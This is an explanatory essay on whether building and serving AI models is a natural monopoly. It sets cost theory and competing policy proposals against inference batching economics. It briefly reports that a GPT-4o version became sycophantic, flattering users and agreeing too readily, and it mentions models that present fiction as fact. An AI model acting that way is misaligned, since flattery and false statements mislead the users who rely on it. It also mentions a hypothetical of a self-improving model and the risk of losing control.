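# Economies of scale in serving AI models, and what natural monopoly regulation offers AI oversight

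## What a natural monopoly is and how AI models are built and served

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can meet all the demand at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. Water, gas and electricity networks are the standard examples. *When Monopoly Comes Naturally* (Borenstein, 2026) describes a hypothetical city where two water companies serve different houses on the same blocks. Both companies would have to lay pipe down every street, and residents would pay for two sets of pipe to get the same water. Governments have usually either owned such utilities or left them in private hands and regulated their prices and their duties to customers.

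Legal scholars and economists disagree over whether the companies that build large AI models are in a similar position to water utilities. Training a leading model is very expensive, while answering one more question with it costs little, which is a lot like laying a pipe and then sending more water through it. If the comparison holds, one company or a handful might end up supplying most AI, and the old tools for governing utilities could be used to govern these companies too. The exact definition of a natural monopoly matters a great deal, because an industry can superficially resemble a utility but have quite different costs.

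### Subadditive cost

Write C(Q) for the lowest total cost at which one firm can produce a quantity Q. The cost function C is subadditive at Q if

C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2)

for every way of splitting Q into two parts q1 and q2, and likewise for every split among three or more firms. A market is a natural monopoly when costs are subadditive at the quantities its customers demand. The economist William Baumol gave the definition this form in 1977, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, start from it when they examine the AI industry.

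The simplest subadditive cost function, which Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, also uses, is C = F + cQ. F is the fixed cost, which does not depend on output, and c is the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit. Two firms sharing the market pay F twice, so together they spend 2F + cQ. However they divide the customers, the second firm adds exactly F to the bill. With F = 10 and c = 1, the totals come out like this:

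| Quantity demanded | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 50% |
| 100 | 110 | 120 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1% |

This function is subadditive at every output, so all three rows describe natural monopolies, but they call for very different policies. At a demand of 10, a second supplier raises the total cost by half. At 1,000 it raises the cost by 1%, which most buyers would gladly pay to be able to switch suppliers. Competition could also offset that increase. If it lowered the marginal cost by 2%, to 0.98, two firms would supply the 1,000 units at a total cost of 1,000, less than the monopolist's 1,010.

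So a proof that AI costs are subadditive would not settle much, because the size of the duplicated cost relative to demand is what matters for policy. Joskow makes a similar point about industries in general. He sees no clear boundary between natural monopolies and imperfectly competitive markets, and notes that many industries with economies of scale sacrifice little by having several firms.

The answer also depends on how the market is defined. In Joskow's example, a supermarket may technically be a natural monopoly within a few streets, but it has no power over shoppers who can easily reach another one. For AI, the market could be defined to include only the very best model or any model good enough for the job.

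### Capacity and minimum efficient scale

The formula C = F + cQ assumes that the fixed cost buys unlimited output, but real plants have limited capacity. Suppose a plant costs 10 and can make at most 100 units, with the marginal cost still at 1. A demand of 1,000 then requires ten plants, and the total cost is 1,100 whether one firm owns all ten, two firms own five each or ten firms own one each, so a single supplier no longer has a cost advantage. It would still have one at a demand of 80, because one plant can cover the whole market and a second would add 10 to the total cost without being needed.

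Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which a producer's average cost stops falling appreciably. In the example it is 100 units. Demand divided by minimum efficient scale is roughly the number of firms a market can support without waste. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, gives the example of a market that buys 50,000 units a year, where a firm's average cost is lowest at 10,000. Five firms can supply that market most cheaply. A market that two firms can supply more cheaply than any other number is a natural duopoly. Growth in demand can turn a natural monopoly into a natural duopoly, or into a market that supports more firms.

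Baumol adds that empirical studies of firms' costs tend to find a flat-bottomed curve, in which average cost falls, stays level over some range of output and may then rise. With such a curve, the number of firms that can supply a market at the lowest cost can vary widely. If each firm's average cost is level from 1,000 to 2,000 units, any number of firms from five to nine can supply 9,000 units at that cost.

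A market can remain a natural monopoly a little beyond minimum efficient scale, the output at which a firm's average cost is lowest. Joskow shows this with the cost function C = 1 + q², for which average cost is lowest at q = 1. At a demand of 1.2, one firm spends 2.44, while two equal firms together spend 2.72. One firm remains cheaper until demand reaches the square root of 2, about 1.41. Beyond that, two firms are cheaper. At a demand of 2, for example, they spend 4 in total, while one firm would spend 5.

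A firm pays some costs once, rather than for each plant. If the product in the ten-plant example also needs a design that costs 50 and that a firm can use in all its plants, one firm spends 1,150 and two firms spend 1,200, because each pays for its own design. Costs are subadditive again, and the duplicate design wastes 50, about 4% of the total. AI companies have both kinds of cost. Training a model is like the design, and the computers that run it are like the plants, so it helps to examine the two separately before adding them up.

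When firms sell several products, costs that fall with size are not enough to create a natural monopoly. It must also be cheaper to make the products together than apart, which economists call economies of scope. Joskow discusses the cost function C = q1 + q2 + (q1q2)^(1/3), in which doubling both outputs less than doubles the cost, but the last term adds a cost when one firm makes both products. Eight units of each product cost 20 in one firm and 16 in two specialised firms. Model providers often use the same model for chat subscriptions, coding tools and direct access for software developers, so economies of scope are at least plausible.

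### Large firms, high fixed costs and network effects

A large firm is not necessarily a natural monopolist. It may be large because the market is big enough for several firms of its size, or it may be the only seller for reasons unrelated to cost, such as a patent or an exclusive franchise. Joskow quotes the legal scholar Richard Posner, who said that natural monopoly refers to the relationship between demand and the technology of supply, not to the actual number of sellers. A natural monopoly market can therefore contain two firms, though this is wasteful, and a single firm can dominate even if the market has room for five.

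High fixed costs don't prove that an industry is a natural monopoly either. In the table above, the fixed cost is the same in every row, and only demand changes. Several older writers included a high ratio of fixed to variable cost in their definitions, but Joskow thinks they confused whether one firm would be cheapest with whether competition would leave only one firm.

Network effects work through demand. A product has them when each additional user makes it more valuable to the others, as on a social network, where people join because their friends have. Such a market can tip towards a single provider even if two could supply it just as cheaply. That provider can also lose its position, and Goldstein and Salib point to how quickly users left MySpace for Facebook. Network effects and natural monopoly can overlap. On a telephone network, the cost per subscriber may rise as the network grows,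 while one network still connects everybody more cheaply than two. In AI, the supposed network effect runs through data. More users supply more training data, which improves the model and attracts more users. That is a claim about how models improve, and someone could accept it while rejecting the claim that AI is a natural monopoly, or the reverse.

### Why governments regulate such markets

Buyers make efficient choices when the price equals marginal cost, because then they buy a unit whenever they value it at more than it costs to produce. But in the first row of the table, a price of 1 brings in only 10 against a total cost of 20. The lowest single price that covers the firm's costs is 2. Borenstein describes the same gap in electricity, where a household may pay 40 cents for a kilowatt-hour that costs society 12 cents to supply. The higher price discourages people from buying electric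 cars and heat pumps, but a price of 12 cents would leave the utility far short of the money it needs for its poles and wires.

An unregulated monopolist has no reason to stop at the break-even price, and competition may not restrain it for long. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. If someone builds a second one, the two owners will undercut each other until the price falls to marginal cost, and neither will recover the cost of building its factory. Joskow describes a longer version, which economists call a war of attrition. Two firms build duplicate facilities and fight on price until one gives up. The survivor then charges the full monopoly price, confident that any newcomer would face the same fight. He sees this pattern in the early history of electricity distribution, railways and urban transit, and more recently in cable television.

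Competition law gives limited help. In the United States, merely having monopoly power is legal, so a firm that reached its position through lower costs has broken no rule, and splitting it up would bring back the duplicated costs. Legislatures therefore turned to direct control. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that capped the charges of Chicago's grain warehouses. For the next half-century, the Court allowed such control only in narrow circumstances, which commentators summed up as necessity combined with monopoly. Independent commissions with their own engineers and accountants became the usual American regulators. Joskow cautions that regulation has its own costs and distortions, so an imperfect market should be compared with an imperfect regulator.

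### Bidding for the market, and contestable markets

Harold Demsetz argued in 1968 that a single supplier does not have to mean a monopoly price, because companies can compete for a market even when they cannot usefully compete within it. A city could auction the exclusive right to serve its residents and give the contract to the company that promised the lowest price. In the example with a demand of 10, a bidder asking 2.50 would lose to one asking 2.20, and the bids would fall towards the break-even price of 2. The contract would then fix the price, so the city would not need a regulator to set it.

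As Joskow notes, the auction needs enough bidders, and they must not collude. Managing the contract after the award is harder. American cities governed their early gas, electricity and telephone companies through roughly similar franchise contracts, though not always awarded by competitive auction, and found they could change little in the terms without the company's consent. State and federal agencies eventually took over most of the work of regulating them. A contract for AI models would probably become outdated even faster, since the product changes within months and nobody can specify today what a good model should do in two years.

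The other doubt comes from Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig, whose theory of contestable markets dates from 1982. A market is perfectly contestable if a newcomer can enter on equal terms with the incumbent and recover all its entry costs when it leaves. Suppose the incumbent in the same example charges 2.50. A newcomer offers 2.40, takes all ten units of demand and collects 24 against costs of 20. It then resells its equipment for what it paid and leaves with its profit before the incumbent responds. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The threat of it would hold a monopolist to a price of 2 without regulation, and a regulator restricted to a single price per unit could not do better without a subsidy.

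Baumol presented perfect contestability as a benchmark and said that real markets rarely if ever meet it. The theory's weak point is sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover by selling its assets or putting them to another use. A water main, for example, has almost no value in any other place or for any other purpose. Incumbents can also change prices much faster than newcomers can build, so a hit-and-run entrant's profit would be gone by the time it entered. Joskow concludes that the case for regulating prices and entry requires both substantial economies of scale and long-lived sunk costs that make up a significant share of total costs. He calls contestability theory "an intellectual diversion" whose main use was to clarify why sunk costs matter.

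### Training, inference and the AI stack

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine what output the model produces from a given input. To train the model, the developer runs it on huge amounts of text and other data, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions, and then adjusts them further by rewarding good performance on tasks. This training happens before the model serves anyone, and it can be enormously expensive for the most capable systems.

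Inference, or serving, means running a trained model to answer requests. Providers measure and price it in tokens, which are pieces of text about three quarters of a word long. Every token takes some computing time, so inference has a marginal cost, although a provider can lower it by processing many users' requests together. Each machine can produce only a limited number of tokens per second. A provider therefore pays for the model once, like the design in the earlier example, but has to keep buying machines, like the plants, as demand grows.

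Some developers keep their weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. Others publish the weights, and anyone can download and serve these open-weight models within the terms of their licences. This matters for the cost argument because ten companies can then compete to serve the same model without anyone paying to train it again.

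*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes the industry as a stack of four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. ChatGPT, for example, is an application built on GPT models, which OpenAI trained largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Many companies work in more than one layer. OpenAI sells both ChatGPT and API access to its models, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft each design chips, rent out computing power, offer models and run applications.

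One layer could be a natural monopoly while the next is not, and layers can also differ in contestability. A developer that leaves the market cannot recover what it spent on a training run. At best it can sell or license the weights, which lose value as better models appear. A company that serves someone else's open-weight model on rented computers has far lower sunk costs and can leave much more easily. On Joskow's test, the case for utility-style regulation is therefore stronger for training than for serving, unless the training cost turns out to be small relative to demand or other developers can reach the same quality for much less.

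Proposals for regulating AI often borrow three tools from the history of utilities. Rate regulation lets the government control the prices a firm may charge, usually based on its costs. Common carriage requires a firm to serve anyone who wants its service on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Structural separation bars a firm in one layer of an industry from owning businesses in another. For instance, a model developer could not own a coding assistant that competes with those of its customers.

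## Three views of the industry and what should be done about it

Scholars who define natural monopoly the same way still disagree about whether governments should apply rate regulation, common carriage and structural separation to AI companies. Some law professors would regulate parts of the industry as public utilities. Other researchers want to keep the market open to newcomers while it is still competitive. A third group would leave the industry's structure alone for now and regulate the dangers of AI directly. The three groups disagree partly about facts, such as how long a lead in AI lasts, and partly about what counts as a utility.

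### Regulating AI as a utility

The cost argument for this view comes from *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (Narechania, 2022). Because training takes so much more computing than answering a query, Narechania expects the average cost of a query to keep falling as an application serves more people. He concludes, in a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, that such applications "seem computationally subadditive".

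The loop between users and training data strengthens Narechania's case, since the first application on the market collects fresh, relevant data from its customers before any competitor can. He concedes that developing ordinary software costs little compared with building a power plant and a grid, so competition between software companies wastes less money than competition between traditional utilities, even if software is technically a natural monopoly. He also concedes that differentiated products can coexist. For example, a single market might have room for one song recommendation service that matches genres and another that matches lyrics.

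*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) extends the argument to the whole AI stack. The many new AI applications run on models, cloud platforms and chips that a few companies control. These companies can charge high prices, favour their own applications over their customers', copy a customer's successful product or buy potential rivals. Customers who have built their software around one supplier may find it expensive to leave.

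Narechania and Sitaraman worry about more than prices. If a single company or location produces an essential component, its failure could disrupt critical infrastructure and much of the economy. Concentration also enriches a small number of executives and shareholders and gives their companies great influence over politics and the information people see. Narechania and Sitaraman also suspect that bias and privacy violations, which most writers on AI treat as separate problems, result partly from market structure.

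Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to act early. They think the basic organisation of the supply chain is fairly stable even though AI products change quickly, so regulators can write useful rules without predicting the next model. They expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases brought after the damage is done. Waiting would also give the companies time to entrench themselves, economically and politically, until strong regulation became unlikely. They don't expect open-source models to solve the problem, because they consider open-source development an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition.

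Besides the three utility tools, they propose industrial policy, rules that would make different companies' systems work together, and public options, which are services the government provides. They also suggest cooperative governance, under which a company's profits would go to its users instead of its shareholders.

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman 2026) relies on a much broader idea of a utility than an industry with subadditive costs, so a study of costs alone could not refute its case for utility regulation. Governments have applied utility principles to railways, shipping, trucking, airlines, pipelines, the post, telephones, broadcasting and banking, and at times to wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses, insurers and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Lawmakers had no checklist for deciding which trades belonged, and Sitaraman compares the test to spotting a family resemblance.

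Utilities usually supply an input to many other activities, and they tend to sell services, which customers cannot trade among themselves as they can goods. Competition between them is also weak, for at least one of these reasons:

- The market is a natural monopoly, or a natural oligopoly that a few firms can supply efficiently.
- The service has network effects.
- A firm has an effective monopoly at the point of sale, over some group of users, or because switching is expensive (functional monopoly).
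- Firms in the same layer have to connect with each other, as postal services in different places do (horizontal interconnection).

Natural monopoly is therefore only one of several ways to meet one part of the test. For example, a blacksmith might have had plenty of competitors in the next town, but they were little use to a rider whose horse had just lost a shoe.

Sitaraman could accept that AI is not a natural monopoly and still want to regulate it. Even if five developers could serve the market as cheaply as one, a hospital that had spent two years building its records system around one developer's model might find it too expensive to switch. That developer could then raise its price or give a rival hospital better terms.

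Some of the tools would lose their justification, though. Protecting a single supplier from competition makes sense only if a second supplier would waste money, while a duty to treat similar customers alike is justified wherever customers depend on a supplier. Sitaraman stresses that utility law was never one fixed set of rules, so he would choose the tools that fit each layer. He also sees utility law as serving many purposes besides holding down prices, including reliable service, universal access, faster construction of infrastructure and limits on oligarchy.

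McNish (2026) keeps natural monopoly as the test but loosens its definition. McNish argues that scholars defined the concept so strictly that it became "a unicorn", easy to describe but impossible to find. McNish proposes a five-part test instead, and uses the revised theory to work out what antitrust, separation rules, nondiscrimination rules and other remedies should each do about the big technology companies.

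A financial crisis might also give Congress a reason to act. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a list of work from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research centre that Sitaraman directs, includes a March 2026 white paper on what to do if AI investment collapses. The paper's proposals include utility-style regulation, a public cloud made from stranded data centres and a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated commercial banking from investment banking.

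### Keeping the market open to newcomers

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek started out close to Narechania's position. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. In September 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable foundation models to tend towards natural monopoly. Brookings' summary of the paper lists several causes besides economies of scale, including the advantage of being first and the scarcity of talent, data and computing power.

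Their assessment of the market had changed by November 2024. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes fierce competition, in which 16 developers had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard and prices barely covered the cost of serving. They still expect the market to tend towards concentration, but later.

Their reasoning turns on two quantities that are both growing. As the cost of building a leading model rises, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. As models become more capable, however, the market also grows. Suppose that every developer has to train a new model each year, that training costs triple annually (about the rate at which Korinek and Vipra say spending on computing for frontier systems had been growing), and that the revenue left over after serving costs only doubles. In billions of dollars, the numbers might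 look like this:

| Year | Revenue left after serving costs | Cost of one leading model | Developers that can recover their costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 18 | 2 |
| 3 | 96 | 54 | 1 |

The market becomes eight times larger, but the number of developers it can support falls from six to one. If the leftover revenue also tripled each year, it would keep supporting six. Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

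They also compare AI with the early years of digital platforms. A first mover attracted many imitators, who competed fiercely and lost money for years. Investors tolerated the losses because each hoped to back the survivor. Eventually the losses became unsustainable, and the one or few surviving platforms began to earn monopoly profits. Fierce competition today therefore does not rule out monopoly later, and may even be a sign that companies expect it.

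Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Foundation models have similar economies of scale, and users are similarly reluctant to switch, but one person gains little directly when another joins ChatGPT. User data helps improve models but is not the main source of improvement. Korinek and Vipra also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough.

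AI has a feedback loop that the platforms lacked. Developers use their own models to write code and do research, so the company with the best internal model may make the fastest progress on the next one. If progress doesn't become too much harder, its lead could keep growing. Korinek and Vipra describe an extreme case in which a model can improve itself without human help and its owner leaves everyone else behind.

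Their other main worry is vertical integration, in which one company operates in several layers of the stack. A cloud provider that also builds models could deny computing power to a rival developer, and a company that owns an office suite could make its own model the default. Companies can get much the same result without a merger, through what Korinek and Vipra call "acquisitions-by-proxy". In March 2024, for example, Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI startup Inflection and paid the company $650 million for a licence.

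Vertical integration can also lower prices. When separate companies make the chips, the model and the application, each adds its own markup, while a single company adds only one. Korinek and Vipra therefore do not propose a general ban. They want antitrust authorities to watch acquisitions and exclusive contracts closely, and to have stronger powers to block mergers that would significantly reduce competition. Undoing a merger often achieves less than blocking it, because intellectual property and business secrets may already have changed hands.

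Korinek and Vipra discuss other measures for each source of concentration. Common technical standards would make it easier to switch models, and data sharing would help newcomers train their own. Governments could also require developers to publish research results and give outsiders prompt access to their best tools. However, data sharing can conflict with privacy law, and open publication may become unsafe as models grow more capable. They accept that governments might have to sacrifice some competition for safety.

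They also borrow from utility law. They suggest that if models become as basic to the economy as electricity, developers might need to serve customers without discrimination. This is close to Sitaraman's position, although they would use the rule to supplement competition and do not propose a regulated monopoly.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, takes a more formal approach. It covers pre-trained models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The study sets out general criteria for a natural monopoly, describes how developers produce a foundation model, adapts the criteria to that process and applies them to the market at the time. It therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether the market will concentrate later, or whether companies in other layers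 will come to control it.

### Leaving the market alone for now

Goldstein and Salib think the other two camps have misjudged the economics of AI, partly because much of those camps' work came out before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap open-weight models and before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. (Sitaraman's 2026 article came out after both.) Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to general-purpose models. They agree that chips and cloud computing look more concentrated, and take no position on how those markets will develop.

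Goldstein and Salib consider training cheap relative to the size of the market, at perhaps $1 billion for a leading model when a single company takes in more than $10 billion a year. Newcomers can also spend far less than the leader by becoming fast followers, developers that reach the leader's current level some months later.

They give two reasons to expect this to continue. Better methods keep reducing the cost of training a model of a given quality, which halves every eight months by one estimate they cite. Performance also rises very slowly with computing power, so a leader has to spend many times more for a moderate improvement, and a company that spends much less can still come close.

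Goldstein and Salib ask what would have happened if the cost of laying railway track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. After four years, a second railway would have cost one sixty-fourth as much as the first. It would still have duplicated the first, but the waste would have been trivial, and slightly better service could have justified it. On this account, the leader in AI can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that its newest model can do and no open-weight model can, and only until competitors catch up.

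Goldstein and Salib also answer the argument about user data by pointing to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress then depends on good problems and well-designed virtual environments, which a company can build without many customers. Too much training on user preferences can even make a model worse. OpenAI had to deal with a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. They acknowledge that data from human activity could become important again if, for instance, a model has to learn an electrician's job by watching and directing a person at work.

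Customers also want different things. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code. If customers are willing to pay for both, no single firm can serve the whole market equally well, whatever its costs.

AI companies could still become enormous. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world in 2045 where 20 years of 10% annual growth have raised global output to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each earn $10 trillion in revenue, but competition has cut their profit margins to about 1%, the level of American grocery stores. Each makes $100 billion in profit, roughly what the most successful technology companies make today, and most of the gains from AI go to others. Goldstein and Salib offer this only as a plausible scenario, to show that an industry can be huge and important without market power.

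The last part of their case applies even if AI does turn out to be a natural monopoly. It draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics for their work on growth through "creative destruction", in which each innovation displaces the one before. In a simple version of their model, a successful innovator earns a monopoly profit of π a year until someone invents something better. If the interest rate is r and better inventions arrive at a rate of λ a year, the innovation is worth

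V = π / (r + λ).

With a profit of 10, an interest rate of 0.05 and λ at 0.45, the innovation is worth 20. If competition or a price cap reduces the profit to 5, the innovation is worth only 10, and companies will spend less on pursuing it. Patents give inventors a temporary monopoly for the same reason. Too little competition is also bad for innovation, because a monopolist that faces little threat has less reason to improve its product. Goldstein and Salib conclude from this work that innovation is greatest at an intermediate level of competition, and they think the AI market may be near that level. A few leading developers earn extra profits for a while, but fast followers soon compete those profits away, which pushes the leaders to innovate again.

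The formula also reveals some tension in Goldstein and Salib's position. Faster followers weaken the case that AI is a natural monopoly, but they also reduce the reward for pushing the frontier forward, because they raise λ. If λ rises from 0.45 to 0.95, the same innovation is worth 10 instead of 20. For their position to hold, leads must be short enough to protect customers but long enough to pay for the research.

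Goldstein and Salib conclude that governments should do nothing about the structure of the model market for now, even if it is a natural monopoly. They most strongly oppose regulating prices and quality as for a utility. Experts disagree deeply about how to improve AI, so a regulator who set quality standards would be guessing, and Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and see which succeed. They doubt that a public competitor would add much when private investment is already so high, though they would support a government project with a goal the market is unlikely to pursue. They also want governments to regulate the risks of AI, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks and loss of control of the systems, but they don't think antimonopoly law is the right way to do it.

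*The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, makes a similar case. Regulators have investigated AI markets for several years, but durable market power and demonstrable harm to competition "remain elusive".

### What the utility model leaves out

In *Public Utility for What?*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen raises a different doubt. She calls wider access to data centres and computing power a good idea, but she objects that utility regulation deals mainly with who gets a service and on what terms, and leaves companies to decide what goes into it and how to design it.

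Electricity is her main example. A regional grid is a natural monopoly whether its power comes from coal, nuclear plants or wind, but the choice among them matters a great deal to the public. American utility regulators concentrated on giving companies an adequate return and customers fair access, while environmental laws such as the Clean Air Act limited pollution from power stations. When it became urgent to redesign the grid around cleaner energy, some of the loudest opposition came from companies that the existing regulations protected.

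Cohen's main concern about AI is training data. Developers train models on huge amounts of material from the internet, much of it from platforms whose design encourages attention-seeking and manipulative content. In her view, this material is part of the reason models still present fiction as fact and sometimes produce antisocial content. A common carriage rule would give everyone equal access to a model with these faults, and a price cap would make it cheaper, but neither would change how the developer built it.

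She would borrow from the regulation of hazardous chemicals, which removes dangerous substances at the start of the supply chain. Developers would have to disclose the sources of their datasets and how they assembled them, and would face restrictions on training with data about users' online engagement, paid promotional material and the output of coordinated fake accounts. She adds that cheaper access to computing power could do harm if it made the industry more dependent on giant, energy-intensive data centres.

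Cohen's politics on this subject are very different from Goldstein and Salib's, but all three worry that utility regulation could freeze an industry in its current form. Goldstein and Salib fear it would prevent companies from finding better designs, while Cohen fears it would protect the companies that benefit from the present design. Sitaraman would reply that utility law has always had many goals and has changed from one industry to the next, so a modern version could cover more than access and price.

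### The questions that divide them

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Narechania expects the average cost of a query to keep falling as a provider grows. Whether that happens depends on how far serving costs fall with scale and how large training costs are by comparison. Korinek and Vipra disagree with Goldstein and Salib about whether rising training costs will outrun the growth of the market, and about whether followers will keep catching up once the leaders can use their best models to speed up their research. Everyone also has to decide whether a model six months behind is a real substitute. It may be good enough for summarising documents but useless to a company defending itself against attackers who have the newest one.

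Evidence on these points would affect the arguments differently. Proof that several developers can serve the market cheaply would seriously weaken Narechania's original argument, but Sitaraman could still point to switching costs or to the few companies that control chips and cloud computing. His argument would be harder to sustain if evidence showed that customers switch models easily and developers have a real choice of suppliers. Cohen's objection would stand in either case, because a competitive market can also produce badly designed models.

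The practical disagreements are about what regulators can do and when they should act. Regulators may be able to require equal treatment of customers even if nobody can set a sensible price for a product that changes every few months, so each tool needs its own assessment. Timing is harder to settle because Narechania and Sitaraman fear that the companies will soon be too powerful to regulate, while Goldstein and Salib fear that early regulation will hold back innovation that would have solved the problem anyway. Korinek and Vipra's merger powers partly resolve this, since a government can create them now and use them only when a particular deal threatens competition.

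## How batching cuts the cost of serving, and where the savings stop

Narechania's cost argument holds only if the average cost of a query keeps falling as a provider grows. That cost falls steeply at first, because a chip can produce text for many users each time it reads the model from memory. But once the chips are fully busy, a provider can grow only by adding more of them. Whether serving favours a single supplier depends on what share of total demand it takes to keep the chips fully busy.

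### Why it is expensive to generate text for one user

Most models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A GPU holds the model's weights in its memory and has to move them to its arithmetic circuits to use them.

Serving a request has two phases. During prefill, the GPU processes the user's prompt. The whole text is already available, so the GPU can work on thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. When a simple model serves a single user, the GPU reads every weight for each token but does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight, so its arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time.

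Batching uses arithmetic units in the GPU that would otherwise sit idle while it reads the model's weights from memory. If 50 people are waiting for answers, the GPU can read the weights once and calculate the next token for all 50. The reading takes no longer than it would for one person, so each token bears a fiftieth of the cost of reading the weights.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, expresses this as a formula. The simplest case is a single GPU that runs a dense model, in which every token uses every weight, and handles only short conversations:

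GPU-seconds per token = max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

- N is the number of weights, also called parameters.
- p is the number of bytes that each weight takes up.
- b is the batch size, the number of users the GPU serves together.
- B is the memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the GPU can read per second.
- C is the number of arithmetic operations the GPU can do per second.

A model with N parameters, stored at p bytes each, takes up pN bytes. A GPU that reads B bytes per second needs pN/B seconds to read the weights, and b users share that time. Each token also needs 2N arithmetic operations, which take 2N/C seconds on a GPU that performs C operations per second, however many users there are. The GPU can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines the cost.

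The two times are equal at a batch size of

b* = pC / (2B).

Each extra user lowers the cost per token until the batch reaches b*, because memory is the bottleneck up to that point. Beyond b*, arithmetic is the bottleneck and extra users no longer lower the cost. The break-even batch depends on the chip and the number of bytes per weight, but not on model size, because N drops out of the equation.

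### A worked example

Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, runs on one Nvidia H100 that rents for $2 an hour. This GPU can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Reading the weights takes 70 billion / 3.35 trillion = 0.0209 seconds. The arithmetic for one token, at two operations per parameter, takes 140 billion / 1,979 trillion = 0.00007 seconds. The break-even batch, at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, is 1,979 / (2 × 3.35), or about 295.

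| Batch size | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 48 | 479 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 48 | 4,790 | $0.12 |
| 295 | 48 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 590 | 24 | 14,100 | $0.04 |

Increasing the batch from one user to 295 cuts the cost of each answer by a factor of almost 300 without slowing any answer. Doubling the batch from there saves nothing more and halves everyone's speed. Erdil therefore recommends that a provider with more than b* requests send the extra ones to another copy of the model.

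As in the ten-plant example, a company with 100 full GPUs has no cost advantage over ten companies with ten full GPUs each. A company also needs little scale to fill a GPU. If each subscriber is waiting for text 1% of the time, about 30,000 subscribers would fill the example GPU.

### What the simple formula leaves out

Real chips fall short of their specifications. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its advertised arithmetic speed and 75% of its bandwidth, which would raise the lowest cost in the table to about $0.06.

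Memory is a more serious constraint. To avoid recalculating the whole conversation for every new token, a GPU stores intermediate results for each token so far, called the key-value cache. *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (Mazurek and Schreiber, 2025) gives the size of this cache as 163 kilobytes per token for Qwen3 32B and 516 kilobytes for Llama 405B. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the weights in the example take up 70. At 163 kilobytes per token, the remaining 10 gigabytes would hold about 61,000 tokens. Divided among 295 users, that is about 200 tokens each, or 150 words of conversation.

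The GPU also has to read each user's cache at every step. Each cache holds only one user's conversation, so the cost per user of reading it does not fall as the batch grows, unlike the cost of reading the weights. Long conversations therefore reduce the benefit of enlarging the batch, as well as limiting its size.

A provider can get more memory and speed by splitting the model across several GPUs, so that each has fewer weights to read. However, the GPUs have to exchange results several times in each layer of the model, and every exchange takes time. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, reaches its top speed of 189 tokens a second on about 24 H100s, and that adding more would slow it down. The amount of data the GPUs exchange also grows in proportion to the batch size, so providers sometimes do better with a batch well below b*.

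Many users will also pay for speed. Erdil could match market prices and speeds by assuming that customers value a token about eight times as much when it arrives twice as fast. In Erdil's full model, with a similarly strong preference for speed, Llama 3 70B runs on seven GPUs with a batch of 136, and each user receives 107 tokens a second at a cost of $0.27 per million tokens. That is about seven times the lowest cost in the simple example, even though it includes speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together.

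Demand for speed makes serving more expensive, but it doesn't necessarily favour large companies. Those seven GPUs would generate about 38 billion tokens a month and rent for about $10,000. A provider with twice the traffic would rent another seven, so its cost per token would be about the same.

### Why mixture-of-experts models need more users

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In most of its layers, a component called a router selects 8 of 256 experts for each token, and one additional expert processes every token.

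This design saves a lot of arithmetic. With the H100 figures from the example, the lowest possible cost per million tokens would be about $0.38 for a dense model of 671 billion parameters, but about $0.02 with only 37 billion parameters active. A provider needs many more simultaneous users to get near the lower figure, though, because different tokens need different experts and the GPU has to read all of them.

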